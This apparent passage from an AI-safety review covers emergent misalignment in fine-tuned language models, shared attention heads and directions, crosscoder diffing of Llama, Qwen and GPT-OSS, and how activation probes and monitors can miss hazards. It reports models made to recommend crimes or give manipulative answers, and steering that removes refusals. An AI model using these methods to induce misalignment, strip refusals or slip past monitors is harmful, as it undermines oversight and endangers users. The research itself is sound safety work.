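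A larger test is feasible. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from scratch to measure how much benchmark scores vary. Chang and colleagues put the compute at about 15,000 GPU-hours per model. Researchers could extend the result to models seven times as large, without repeating the pretraining, by giving those ten models the same safety training and comparing their refusals prompt by prompt.

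## Emergent misalignment across independent fine-tunes

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave harmfully in areas the examples don't cover, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who named the effect, fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model trained this way may praise dictators or recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

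The internal changes behind emergent misalignment often recur when researchers fine-tune the same model on different harmful data, whereas refusal failures differ between pretraining runs. Emergent misalignment is therefore the main case in which safety-relevant internals reproduce.

Most studies have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and count a coherent answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. The misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original rate was 20% on eight questions picked for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the rate also depends on the judge and the thresholds, so rates from different studies aren't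 comparable.

### A direction shared by several fine-tunes

To look for a common internal cause, researchers often compute a mean-difference direction. They take a set of misaligned answers and a set of aligned ones, record the residual stream at one layer while the model processes each answer, and average over the answer's tokens. The direction is then

v = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

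After scaling v to length 1, they can ablate it by replacing each activation h with

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The number v·h is how far h extends along v. If it is 3, the edit subtracts 3 units along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to several fine-tunes of one Qwen2.5 model. According to Nadaf, the directions from different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one model's direction at every layer lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in models fine-tuned on other data with other settings removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

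The ablations are better evidence than the cosines, because a few dominant directions account for much of the variation in a model's activations and can make any two directions look alike. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a cosine of about 0.80 between the misalignment directions of the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen2.5 model, but only about 0.31 after correcting for this effect. But dominant directions can't explain all of the agreement. Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between the shifts that three fine-tunes caused in a model's activations, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

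The agreement also depends on the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on three datasets. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Part of the difference comes from the format. When they rewrote the medical advice as code-completion tasks for a Qwen model, the similarity between the directions for the original and rewritten versions was only 0.46.

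Ablating the code direction in the OLMo model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, while ablating the medical direction lowered it to 1.30%. The increase is hard to interpret, because removing a nearly perpendicular direction should leave the medical one almost intact. Ablating a random direction would show whether the increase is specific to the code direction or comes from this kind of edit in general. Either way, a monitor built from one kind of harmful fine-tuning could miss another, even in copies of the same model.

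### Three attention heads in common

Two models could share a direction but use different components to produce it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a small trained correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. Because the three models share the same frozen weights, they could compare heads by number, as in the BERT runs.

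For each model, they computed a direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this turned the residual stream at layer 23 towards that direction. Of the 368 heads in the layers before that point, three were in the top five for every fine-tune: heads 1 and 4 of layer 21, and head 3 of layer 18.

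If all heads were equally likely to make each list, the expected number on all three would be

368 × (5/368)³ ≈ 0.001

This baseline makes the result look more surprising than it is. All the selected heads are in layers 17 to 22, perhaps because heads just before layer 23 affect it most directly. Restricting the baseline to the 96 heads in those layers raises the expected number to about 0.014.

The three runs also had much more in common than the baseline assumes. They started from the same weights and used the same seed. All three directions came from the same pairs of answers, which the medical model had written, so the directions may be similar partly because the text was identical. Across all 368 heads, the rankings of any two models had a correlation between 0.46 and 0.60. If these shared conditions favoured the same ten heads every time, and each list contained a random five of the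 ten, the expected number of heads on all three lists would be 1.25.

A harmless fine-tune would provide a fairer baseline. If the same heads ranked highest in a model trained on good medical advice, the overlap would mostly show which heads change under any fine-tuning of this model. The two heads on each list that aren't common to all three may also vary partly by chance, as components near the cutoff do in other circuit searches.

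### Restoring the original outputs

A second experiment tested whether the selected heads affect behaviour. As each fine-tuned model wrote answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's outputs. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the top five.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, intact model | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored (average) |
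|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every model, restoring the selected heads reduced misalignment more than restoring any of the ten random sets, and the answers stayed at least as coherent. The advantage over the random average was 42.8 percentage points for the financial model, 31.5 for the sports model, and only 10.6 for the medical model (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2).

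These figures come from nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the 16-point drop in the medical model could come entirely from two prompts. The nine prompts also seem to provoke more misalignment than most, since the intact models' rates on a wider set of 168 prompts were between 26.8% and 34.5%. Because the researchers restored all five heads together, the table doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the three shared ones.

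They tested the three shared heads separately by copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another. Here they measured how much the model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one, using the difference in average log-probability per token:

share recovered = (preference with donor's outputs − preference with original outputs) / (normal preference − preference with original outputs)

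The financial model's normal preference was 0.013. It fell to −0.107 with the original model's head outputs but only to −0.037 with the medical model's, so the medical heads recovered 0.070 of the 0.120 lost, or about 58%. When Haseeb and Tahir averaged the share recovered on each prompt, the six transfers between models ranged from 59% to 119%. The shared heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least when the models score fixed answers to these nine prompts.

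This shows that the heads are relevant to safety but not that they are important to performance. Restoring a head's original output undoes only what fine-tuning changed, so it should have little effect on ordinary abilities. The number of correct answers on 30 mathematics questions changed by at most one. Removing the heads entirely might damage ordinary abilities much more.

### How reliably the effect appears

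Harmful fine-tuning doesn't always produce emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, and a judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Only two of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both seeds, and three more with one seed.

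| Model | Gap in alignment score, first seed | Gap in alignment score, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The mechanism may therefore recur in the models that become misaligned, even though it is harder to predict whether a model will become misaligned. But counting significant results exaggerates the seed's influence. Llama-3.1-70B counts as inconsistent because of a gap of 0.99, while Qwen3-235B, with a gap of 1.02, counts as consistent. All five models in the table had a positive gap with both seeds. The seed clearly changed the measured size of the effect, but there is less evidence that it determined whether the effect occurred.

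Timing could explain some of the difference between seeds. The models learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. Qwen3-235B had no significant misalignment up to step 24 of about 40 with one seed, and up to step 12 with the other. If training had stopped at step 20, only the first run would have looked safe.

The type of data makes a larger difference than the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly more misaligned. Part of that increase was almost guaranteed, because sentences about harm and human safety are close to the subject of the training data. Still, Haseeb and Tahir also used advice, so the low rate for insecure code doesn't mean their result depended on lucky seeds.

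The rate of misalignment also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code using LoRA corrections of different ranks. A higher rank lets the correction change the weights in more independent ways. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, and was only about 0.3% when they trained all the weights. The contrast between low-rank and full training held for four seeds. But when they trained all the weights on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model with little room to change uses a general tendency towards harmful behaviour as a shortcut, while one with more room can learn the narrow coding task without that tendency.

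The wording of the examples may matter too. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found almost no misalignment in 8-billion-parameter Llama and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on incorrect advice, but much more in those trained on answers written in an evil character. They counted as misalignment only clear intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or unethical acts, which may explain part of the difference from other studies.

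### Structure the model already had

The main limitation of the evidence for recurrence is that the fine-tunes all start from one model. If that model already has a direction that represents reckless speakers, and several attention heads write to it, every harmful fine-tune could strengthen that direction through the same heads. The results would then agree even though no run had built the mechanism independently. Fine-tuning a model from another pretraining run might strengthen a different structure.

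Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral instruction. It then processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description. From many such differences, Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subject areas, including code.

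On average, the reckless-speaker subspaces for two areas overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 4/5120, or about 0.0008, for random subspaces. As with the shared heads, the random baseline is easy to beat. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal or casual, overlapped even more (0.801), because a contrast that means the same thing in every area will produce similar directions in each. However, about 82% of the structure shared by the reckless-speaker subspaces lay outside the structure shared by the style subspaces, so it wasn't just a difference in tone.

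Nadaf then removed the subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's signal to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random signal of equal strength produced none.

These results support the idea that harmful fine-tunes reuse existing structure. An important weakness of the removal experiment is that the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, with its score falling from 0.902 to zero, so the edit may have prevented it from learning to act as any kind of bad adviser. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning had a much smaller effect, eliminating only 36% of the misalignment, so other parts of the model may carry much of the behaviour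 once it has formed.

Nadaf studied an instruction-tuned model, so the structure could have come from pretraining or from later training. Drake and Eberstadt found signs of it in a Qwen2.5 base model, before any post-training. A classifier using their misalignment direction reached an AUROC of about 0.89 on that model (chance is 0.5). They also transferred the direction between two models that shared only their pretraining, and the second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that at least part of the structure dates from before post-training.

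The original model also seems to influence which prompts will produce harmful answers. Li and colleagues measured each prompt's distance from the harmful training examples in the original model's activation space. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts led to more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 at the best layer. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly reports that activations from before fine-tuning can predict how misaligned a model's answers to particular prompts will be.

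A common direction doesn't make the behaviour easy to control. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, and this held for three training seeds. Ablation only removes the activations' component along the direction, whereas steering pushes that component past zero. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training may compensate for this push, leaving the model more misaligned when the steering stops.

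### Models with separate pretraining

Comparing models from separate pretraining runs is a stronger test, and the evidence so far is mixed. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code. He computed a direction for each model by subtracting the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's. He counted how many of 115 questions unrelated to programming drew answers containing code or references to insecure code.

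Subtracting a model's own direction reduced this number by 21 to 51 answers. Random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models, and the result for Gemma was borderline. Syed then fitted linear maps between the models' activation spaces and used them to transfer the directions. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the number of such answers, by up to 46, but random or perpendicular directions worked about as well. So each model had a usable direction, but the transfers gave no evidence of a signal shared between models.

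This doesn't show that the mechanism differs between pretraining runs. The four models differ in design and data as well as seed, and 115 prompts are few for fitting a map between spaces with more than a thousand dimensions. Unwanted code is also a poor measure of harm, since a model could insert code into every answer without becoming malicious. For refusal, by contrast, a fitted rotation did transfer a direction between pretraining runs that shared a design and data recipe.

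The kinds of feature that change may be more consistent across models than the directions themselves. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine four models after harmful fine-tuning. In all four, the training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. This fits the weak form of universality, but the researchers sorted the features into these categories by hand, and two features in the same broad category can respond to quite different text.

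A direct test would apply the same harmful fine-tuning to several models that differ only in their pretraining seed, fit a rotation between each pair, and check whether a transferred direction works better than a random one. The pretraining data would have to stay the same, because it can change a model's behaviour even without harmful fine-tuning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on mostly similar text that differed in how it discussed AI. On one set of questions offering an aligned and a misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices ranged from 9% to 51% across the models, and some of the differences remained after identical post-training.

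Pretraining data may also affect how far misalignment spreads after harmful fine-tuning. In an artificial setting where researchers controlled all the training data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of the pretraining data showed the misaligned version of a task. For a harder task, misalignment seemed to spread to other areas only if the model had seen enough of that version in pretraining. If language models work the same way, two models could respond differently to identical harmful fine-tuning because only one had learned the necessary structure in pretraining.

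## Features found in only one of two models

If only one of two models has learned something dangerous, researchers who study what the models share will not find it. This is probably the best reason to look at the parts that differ. Tests written for earlier models may not cover a hazard that only a new model has.

Model diffing is the comparison of two models' internals. Most of this work compares a model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended it to models from different developers in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They suggest, hypothetically, that diffing could have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its release.

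### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes in activations from two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the researchers pair activations from matching places in it. If one model treats "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the researchers pair the activation at "1989" with the one at "9".

Each model has its own encoder W and decoder D, but the two share one list z of feature activations. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder computes

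z = f(½(W_A x_A + W_B x_B))

x̂_A = D_A z and x̂_B = D_B z

where x_A and x_B are the paired activations and f keeps only the largest values, about 200 per token in this study. Every feature i therefore has one direction in model A, dᵢᴬ, and another in model B, dᵢᴮ. Their relative lengths show which model uses the feature:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value of 0.5 means that both use it equally, and a value of 1 means that only model A does.

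Training favours shared features, because few features can be active at once and the loss is the sum of both models' errors. For example, a feature that reduces each model's error by 3 lowers the loss by 6, so training favours it over a feature that reduces model A's error by 5 and doesn't help model B. In a standard crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of 0.89. At that value, a feature's direction in Qwen is still about an eighth as long as its direction in Llama.

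Jiralerspong and Bricken's version, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves part of the dictionary for each model. In their main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 features could read from and write to only the first model, 5% only the second, and the other 90% both. During training, errors in reconstructing one model then don't directly change the other model's exclusive features. The researchers choose these shares in advance, so the number of exclusive features is not a finding. If a model has fewer features of its own than its reserved space can hold, the rest can fill with features that the other model also has.

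They tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, with 51 exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two other crosscoder designs, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, but it usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive. Real models may produce more of these errors, because in the artificial data a single linear map plus a constant shift relates every shared concept in one model to its counterpart in the other.

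### What the exclusive features controlled

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. They then steered the models by adding or subtracting single features.

| Feature | Model | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen | Propaganda-like answers | Franker answers about Tiananmen Square, where the model normally refuses |
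| American exceptionalism | Llama | Strong claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Refuses harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | Attempts to reproduce copyrighted text |

The DeepSeek model had a similar Communist Party feature, and GPT-OSS had one that made it claim to be ChatGPT. When the researchers subtracted the copyright feature, GPT-OSS mostly invented text instead of reciting the real work, so the feature seems to control refusal and not knowledge. The copyright feature is also the best evidence that diffing can find something unexpected, because earlier work had led the researchers to look for the political features.

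They checked the two political features by steering both models at many strengths on 30 prompts and having a language model judge the outputs. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. For a second check, they learned a linear map between the two models' activations without using the crosscoder, used it to transfer a feature from one model to the other, and steered both models. The judge rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. All the features in the table had an exclusivity score of 5, the maximum.

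However, a failed translation gets the same score as a feature that the other model lacks. One Llama feature with the top score of 5 made Llama write about floating islands. Qwen can surely write about them too, but the translated feature made it repeat phrases about "the user" until its text broke down. A random sample of other features that scored 5 included ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and installing software on Ubuntu.

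Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that a representation exclusive to one model may encode a concept that both models have. Llama may also have the concept of alignment with the Communist Party. They claim only that Qwen has a direction for it with no direct linear counterpart in Llama.

### Missed features and false alarms

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because, in a safety audit, missing a critical feature costs more than flagging a spurious one, which later tests can rule out. In general, a feature is worth checking if

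probability that it is a real hazard × cost of missing the hazard > cost of the check

The exclusive parts of the Llama–Qwen dictionary contained 9,262 interpretable features. Five of these, about 1 in 1,850, had both a clear interpretation and a clear steering effect that matched a difference between the models. If missing such a feature were 10,000 times as bad as spending the effort on one check, checking all 9,262 would be worthwhile.

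But this argument only works if the later tests keep the real hazards. The researchers couldn't inspect thousands of features by hand, so a language model first picked out 602 whose written explanations sounded concerning. This step could discard the feature for a backdoor trigger if its explanation sounded harmless. If a crosscoder finds 90% of hazards and each of two later filters keeps 70% of those that reach it, 44% of the hazards remain.

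Crosscoders also miss some features because of chance in their own training, as ordinary sparse autoencoders do. Across three crosscoders trained on the same two models with different seeds, only the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time. The features for American exceptionalism, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese "debt trap" lending each appeared twice, and five other political features appeared only once.

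### Alarming features are a selected sample

Researchers tend to report the exclusive features that look alarming, which makes exclusive features seem more dangerous than they are. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of them capture no meaningful difference in behaviour. Even among the 602 that the language model flagged, 429 concerned sexual content, violence or hacking, and many had a close equivalent among the other model's exclusive features. Llama and Qwen also refused such content in similar ways.

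The 602 flagged features are 6.5% of the interpretable exclusive ones. This percentage means little without the one for shared features, which may be just as high. Some shared features are clearly relevant to safety. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama act "evil" and translated it for Qwen using only the ten shared features closest to it. These included features for torture, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety measures. Steering Qwen with the translated direction produced manipulative, predatory answers. An auditor who examined only exclusive features would have missed all of these shared features.

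A behaviour found in only one model can also depend on features that both models share. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version that reinforcement learning had taught to call external tools. Strengthening one exclusive feature raised the tuned model's rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts, while strengthening 38 shared features raised it by 62.5 points. Passing the original model's activations through the crosscoders also raised that model's rate from 0% to an average of 6.8%, without any fine-tuning. The new ability was therefore concentrated in the exclusive features but did not depend on them alone.

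A dangerous behaviour could be even harder to find this way. Two models might have the same features at the layer the crosscoder reads, while only one model's later layers turn them into a harmful action. Only that model would then have the hazard, as the argument for diffing assumes, but no exclusive feature at that layer would reveal it.

The number of features that appear exclusive to one model depends heavily on the tool used to find them. An older type of crosscoder has flaws that can hide a feature's presence in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that these flaws affected most of the features that this crosscoder assigned only to a chat model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four models from different families, each with about 1 billion parameters. The dictionary explained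 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders did, and all four models used most of its features about equally.

That near-equal use comes partly from the training, which makes each model's feature activations reconstruct the other models too. The high explained variance is better evidence that the models can share many features. Still, the separate autoencoders explained 83.1% of the variance on average and the shared dictionary 80.3%, and a rare but dangerous feature could easily be part of that 2.8-point difference.

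### Helpful and harmful features in medical models

*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about harm, because it measures clinical errors in three models that write reports on chest X-rays. For each model, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, switched off about 500 preselected features per layer one at a time, and counted the false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severities in 100 reports. They classed a feature as one to boost if errors rose without it, and as one to suppress if errors fell.

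They report that the features to boost overlapped by 65% to 75% between models, compared with 41% to 58% for the features to suppress, which they link to hallucination. They conclude that models share ways of writing good reports but hallucinate in different ways. In one of the models, the features to boost often responded to general habits of careful radiology, such as stating that a finding is absent. The features to suppress often responded to stock phrases, such as a closing list of conditions the patient doesn't have.

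These percentages don't mean that 65% to 75% of the features had a counterpart. The researchers took the top 100 features in each model and recorded which type of error each one affected most. The overlap compares only these four shares:

| | False finding | Missing finding | Wrong location | Wrong severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model B | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
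| Smaller share | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Larger share | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

In this invented example, the overlap is the sum of the smaller shares divided by the sum of the larger ones, 80/120, or 67%. Two models with unrelated features could score 100%. The method of choosing the top 100 also draws on each error type in turn, which tends to make the shares similar.

The gap between helpful and harmful features is also uncertain. Its confidence intervals come from only four layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues write that the intervals for the two kinds never overlap, but they overlap for one pair of models (0.56 to 0.94 for features to boost and 0.45 to 0.71 for features to suppress).

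The labels also depend on the type of error. Switching off one feature reduced missing findings by 0.09 per report but increased false findings by 0.14. When the researchers suppressed and boosted the chosen features together in one model, its test reports had 654 fewer missing findings but 1,112 more false ones, and total errors rose by 635. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that harmful features vary more between models, but it doesn't establish this for individual features.

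### What 162 vision models share

A much larger comparison shows how universal and model-specific parts differ in content. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they calculated how similar its activations were for every pair of images, then summarized these similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every image a score of zero or more. For example, one dimension might give high scores to animals and another to red things.

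The study matched the dimensions of each pair of models one-to-one. A dimension's universality score is its average squared cosine similarity with its matches in the other 161 models, adjusted so that 0 is the level of agreement expected by chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54.

People who looked at the top images for a sample of dimensions found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Universal dimensions mostly grouped objects by category or meaning, while the model-specific ones that people could interpret mostly reflected colour, texture and other visual properties. Similarly, unstable features in sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 responded mostly to surface properties of the text.

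The model-specific dimensions were about as important to these models' representations as the universal ones, at least by one measure. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension and measured how much worse the remaining dimensions explained the model's similarities. The rank correlation between this loss and universality was 0.01 across all dimensions, and the median correlation within a model was 0.08. But removing a dimension from a summary of the representation differs from ablating part of the network, and the study didn't test harmful behaviour.

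The finding about interpretability may matter more for monitoring, because people would probably struggle to recognize a hazard if it lay in a model-specific dimension. The researchers acknowledge that some of these dimensions may look meaningless only because the method can't separate overlapping features.

### What a comparison of two reruns would add

None of these studies isolates the effect of the training seed. Llama and Qwen also differ in developer, design and data, so a feature that only Qwen has could still be reproducible. If the Communist Party feature comes from the data that Qwen's developers chose, a second Qwen trained on the same data would probably have it too. A feature that Qwen shares with Llama could also be missing from a second run of Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their exclusive features come from.

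Training a crosscoder on two runs of the same recipe would remove the differences in design and data, but no published study appears to have done this. In the closest study, *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a small dense model and a small mixture of experts from scratch on the same data. A mixture of experts sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. They classified 18,940 of their crosscoder's features as shared, 3,226 as exclusive to the dense model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture of experts.

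The design still differs, and the counts are doubtful. Chaudhari and colleagues forced some of the shared features to have the same direction in both models. In independently trained models, the same feature would normally have unrelated directions, as the refusal directions did in Chang and colleagues' experiment. A comparison with a second dense model trained from another seed would have shown how many of the 3,226 features were due to the design.

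Any comparison of reruns would also need to measure the tool's false alarms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that its method found no spurious features when comparing two identical copies of a Llama model, but this is an easy test because the copies' coordinates already match. A harder control would rotate one copy's activations before the comparison. Both copies would still contain the same information, so every exclusive feature would be a false alarm. If this control produced 900 exclusive features and a comparison with a second training run produced 1,000, the seed would account for only about 100 of them.

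Researchers could measure how many features depend on the seed using the Pythia runs that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released with *PolyPythias*, but these models have had no safety training. The models that Chang and colleagues trained to refuse harmful requests would be better for testing whether features found in only one model matter for safety. Researchers could steer a random sample of these features, along with shared features that fire equally often, and compare how much each group changes the models' refusals.

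## Where to direct monitoring and interpretability effort

Nobody has yet compared enough training reruns to say how much of a model's risk lies in parts that don't appear in other runs. Developers still have to decide what their interpretability researchers should work on, and there is a reasonable case for each of three policies.

Developers could study reproducible parts first. A finding about such a part will probably hold for the next model, and checking it there takes less work than a new investigation. A hazard in a reproducible part would also recur in every retrained copy until someone addressed it. In GPT-2, the neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that recur are easier to interpret than the rest and seem to matter more for performance. Developers may also be able to make more parts reproducible, for example by adding weight decay or pooling several SAEs.

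Researchers have a reason to study variable parts first, because general knowledge helps least with them. Developers' tests for earlier models already cover much of what recurs, but nobody has looked for hazards specific to the new run. Identically trained models fail on partly different harmful requests, and some features appear in only one of two models. However, many variable parts seem to do very little, so a lot of investigations would find nothing. Researchers would also have to repeat the successful ones for the next model.

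Alternatively, researchers could ablate or steer parts of the model, measure how refusals or deception change, and study the parts with the largest effects. They would use reproducibility only to judge how widely a finding applies. The best argument for this approach is the pruning experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which removing a few weights stopped refusals. Average loss would have been a poor guide to those weights, and nobody knows whether reproducibility would have been a better one. But researchers can only measure a behaviour they know how to trigger, so they would still need some open-ended searches, such as comparing a new model with the previous one.

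### A hypothetical budget for ten models

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has 1,900 working days to spend on ten successive models, and investigating one part takes 10 days. If the part is reproducible, the team investigates it once and then takes 1 day to check the finding on each of the nine later models, which makes 19 days. If the part is specific to one run, the team has to investigate a new one in every model, which makes 100 days. The team can therefore cover 100 reproducible parts or 19 run-specific ones in each model.

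Each model has 200 reproducible parts and 200 run-specific parts, and the run-specific parts account for a share s of the total risk. Within each kind, 20 dangerous parts account for 80% of the risk. Finding them requires screening every part for its effect on harmful behaviour, which takes 20 days per model. Suppose for now that the screen is perfect. After screening, 1,700 days remain, enough to study all 20 dangerous reproducible parts and 13 of the 20 dangerous run-specific parts.

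| Share of risk in run-specific parts (s) | Risk covered by studying reproducible parts | Risk covered by studying variable parts | Risk covered by screening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 2% | 74% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% | 66% |
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 58% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 9% | 65% |

In the last row, the team that screens does best by ignoring the reproducible parts and studying 17 dangerous run-specific ones.

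Without a screen, the choice depends on the total cost of a reproducible finding, Cᵣ, and of a run-specific one, Cᵥ. Studying variable parts is better only if

s > Cᵥ / (Cᵣ + Cᵥ)

Here the threshold is 100/119, or 84%. For a team with only one model to study, both kinds of finding take 10 days and the threshold falls to 50%. It also falls if findings carry over between models less well than hoped. This is likely, because successive models differ in data and design as well as seed. If 30% of the checks fail and each failure requires a new 10-day investigation, a reproducible finding takes 46 days on average and the threshold is 68%.

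The results in the last column are so good mostly because the screen is perfect. If it were no better than chance, the team would waste 200 days and cover 22% of the risk at s = 50%, compared with 25% without the screen. A useful screen can therefore add much more coverage than the three percentage points lost to a useless one. But a screen that systematically misses hazards with unknown triggers could be worse than chance, because it would direct researchers away from them.

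There is no good estimate of s. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 61% of the prompts that got past one model's refusals at least nine times in ten did so equally reliably on a model from another run of the same recipe, compared with 75% for two models from the same run. Many failures therefore carry over between runs, but these figures count prompts and don't show which parts of the network cause the failures.

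Speeding up run-specific work may be the most promising way to change the calculation. If researchers could redo a run-specific finding in 2 days for each new model, covering ten models would take 28 days instead of 100, and the threshold would fall to 60%. Activation probes come close to this speed.

### How a probe works

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. To fit one, researchers collect texts with and without some property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and label them. They run the model on each text and record its activations h at one layer, often averaged over the tokens. They then search for a direction w and a constant b that make

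p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the others. If w·h is 3 and b is −1, then p is 0.88. A monitor with a threshold of 0.95 would let this text through.

The direction w can be completely different in the next training run without causing a problem. Suppose the second run's activations are the first run's after a rotation R. The direction Rw then gives the same scores, because

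(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

Researchers don't need to know R, because fitting a new probe on the same labelled texts will find a direction that works. They also don't need to know which heads or neurons write the signal. Most of these probes read the residual stream, which may vary less between runs than the heads do.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves a more general version for a model's last layer. If two models have last layers with the same number of dimensions and give identical scores to every possible output, then under standard assumptions their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear transformation. Every linear probe on one model's last layer therefore has an exact counterpart on the other's. Real training runs don't produce models with identical outputs, and monitors often read middle layers, so in practice the proof is a reason to expect refitting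 a probe to work but doesn't guarantee it.

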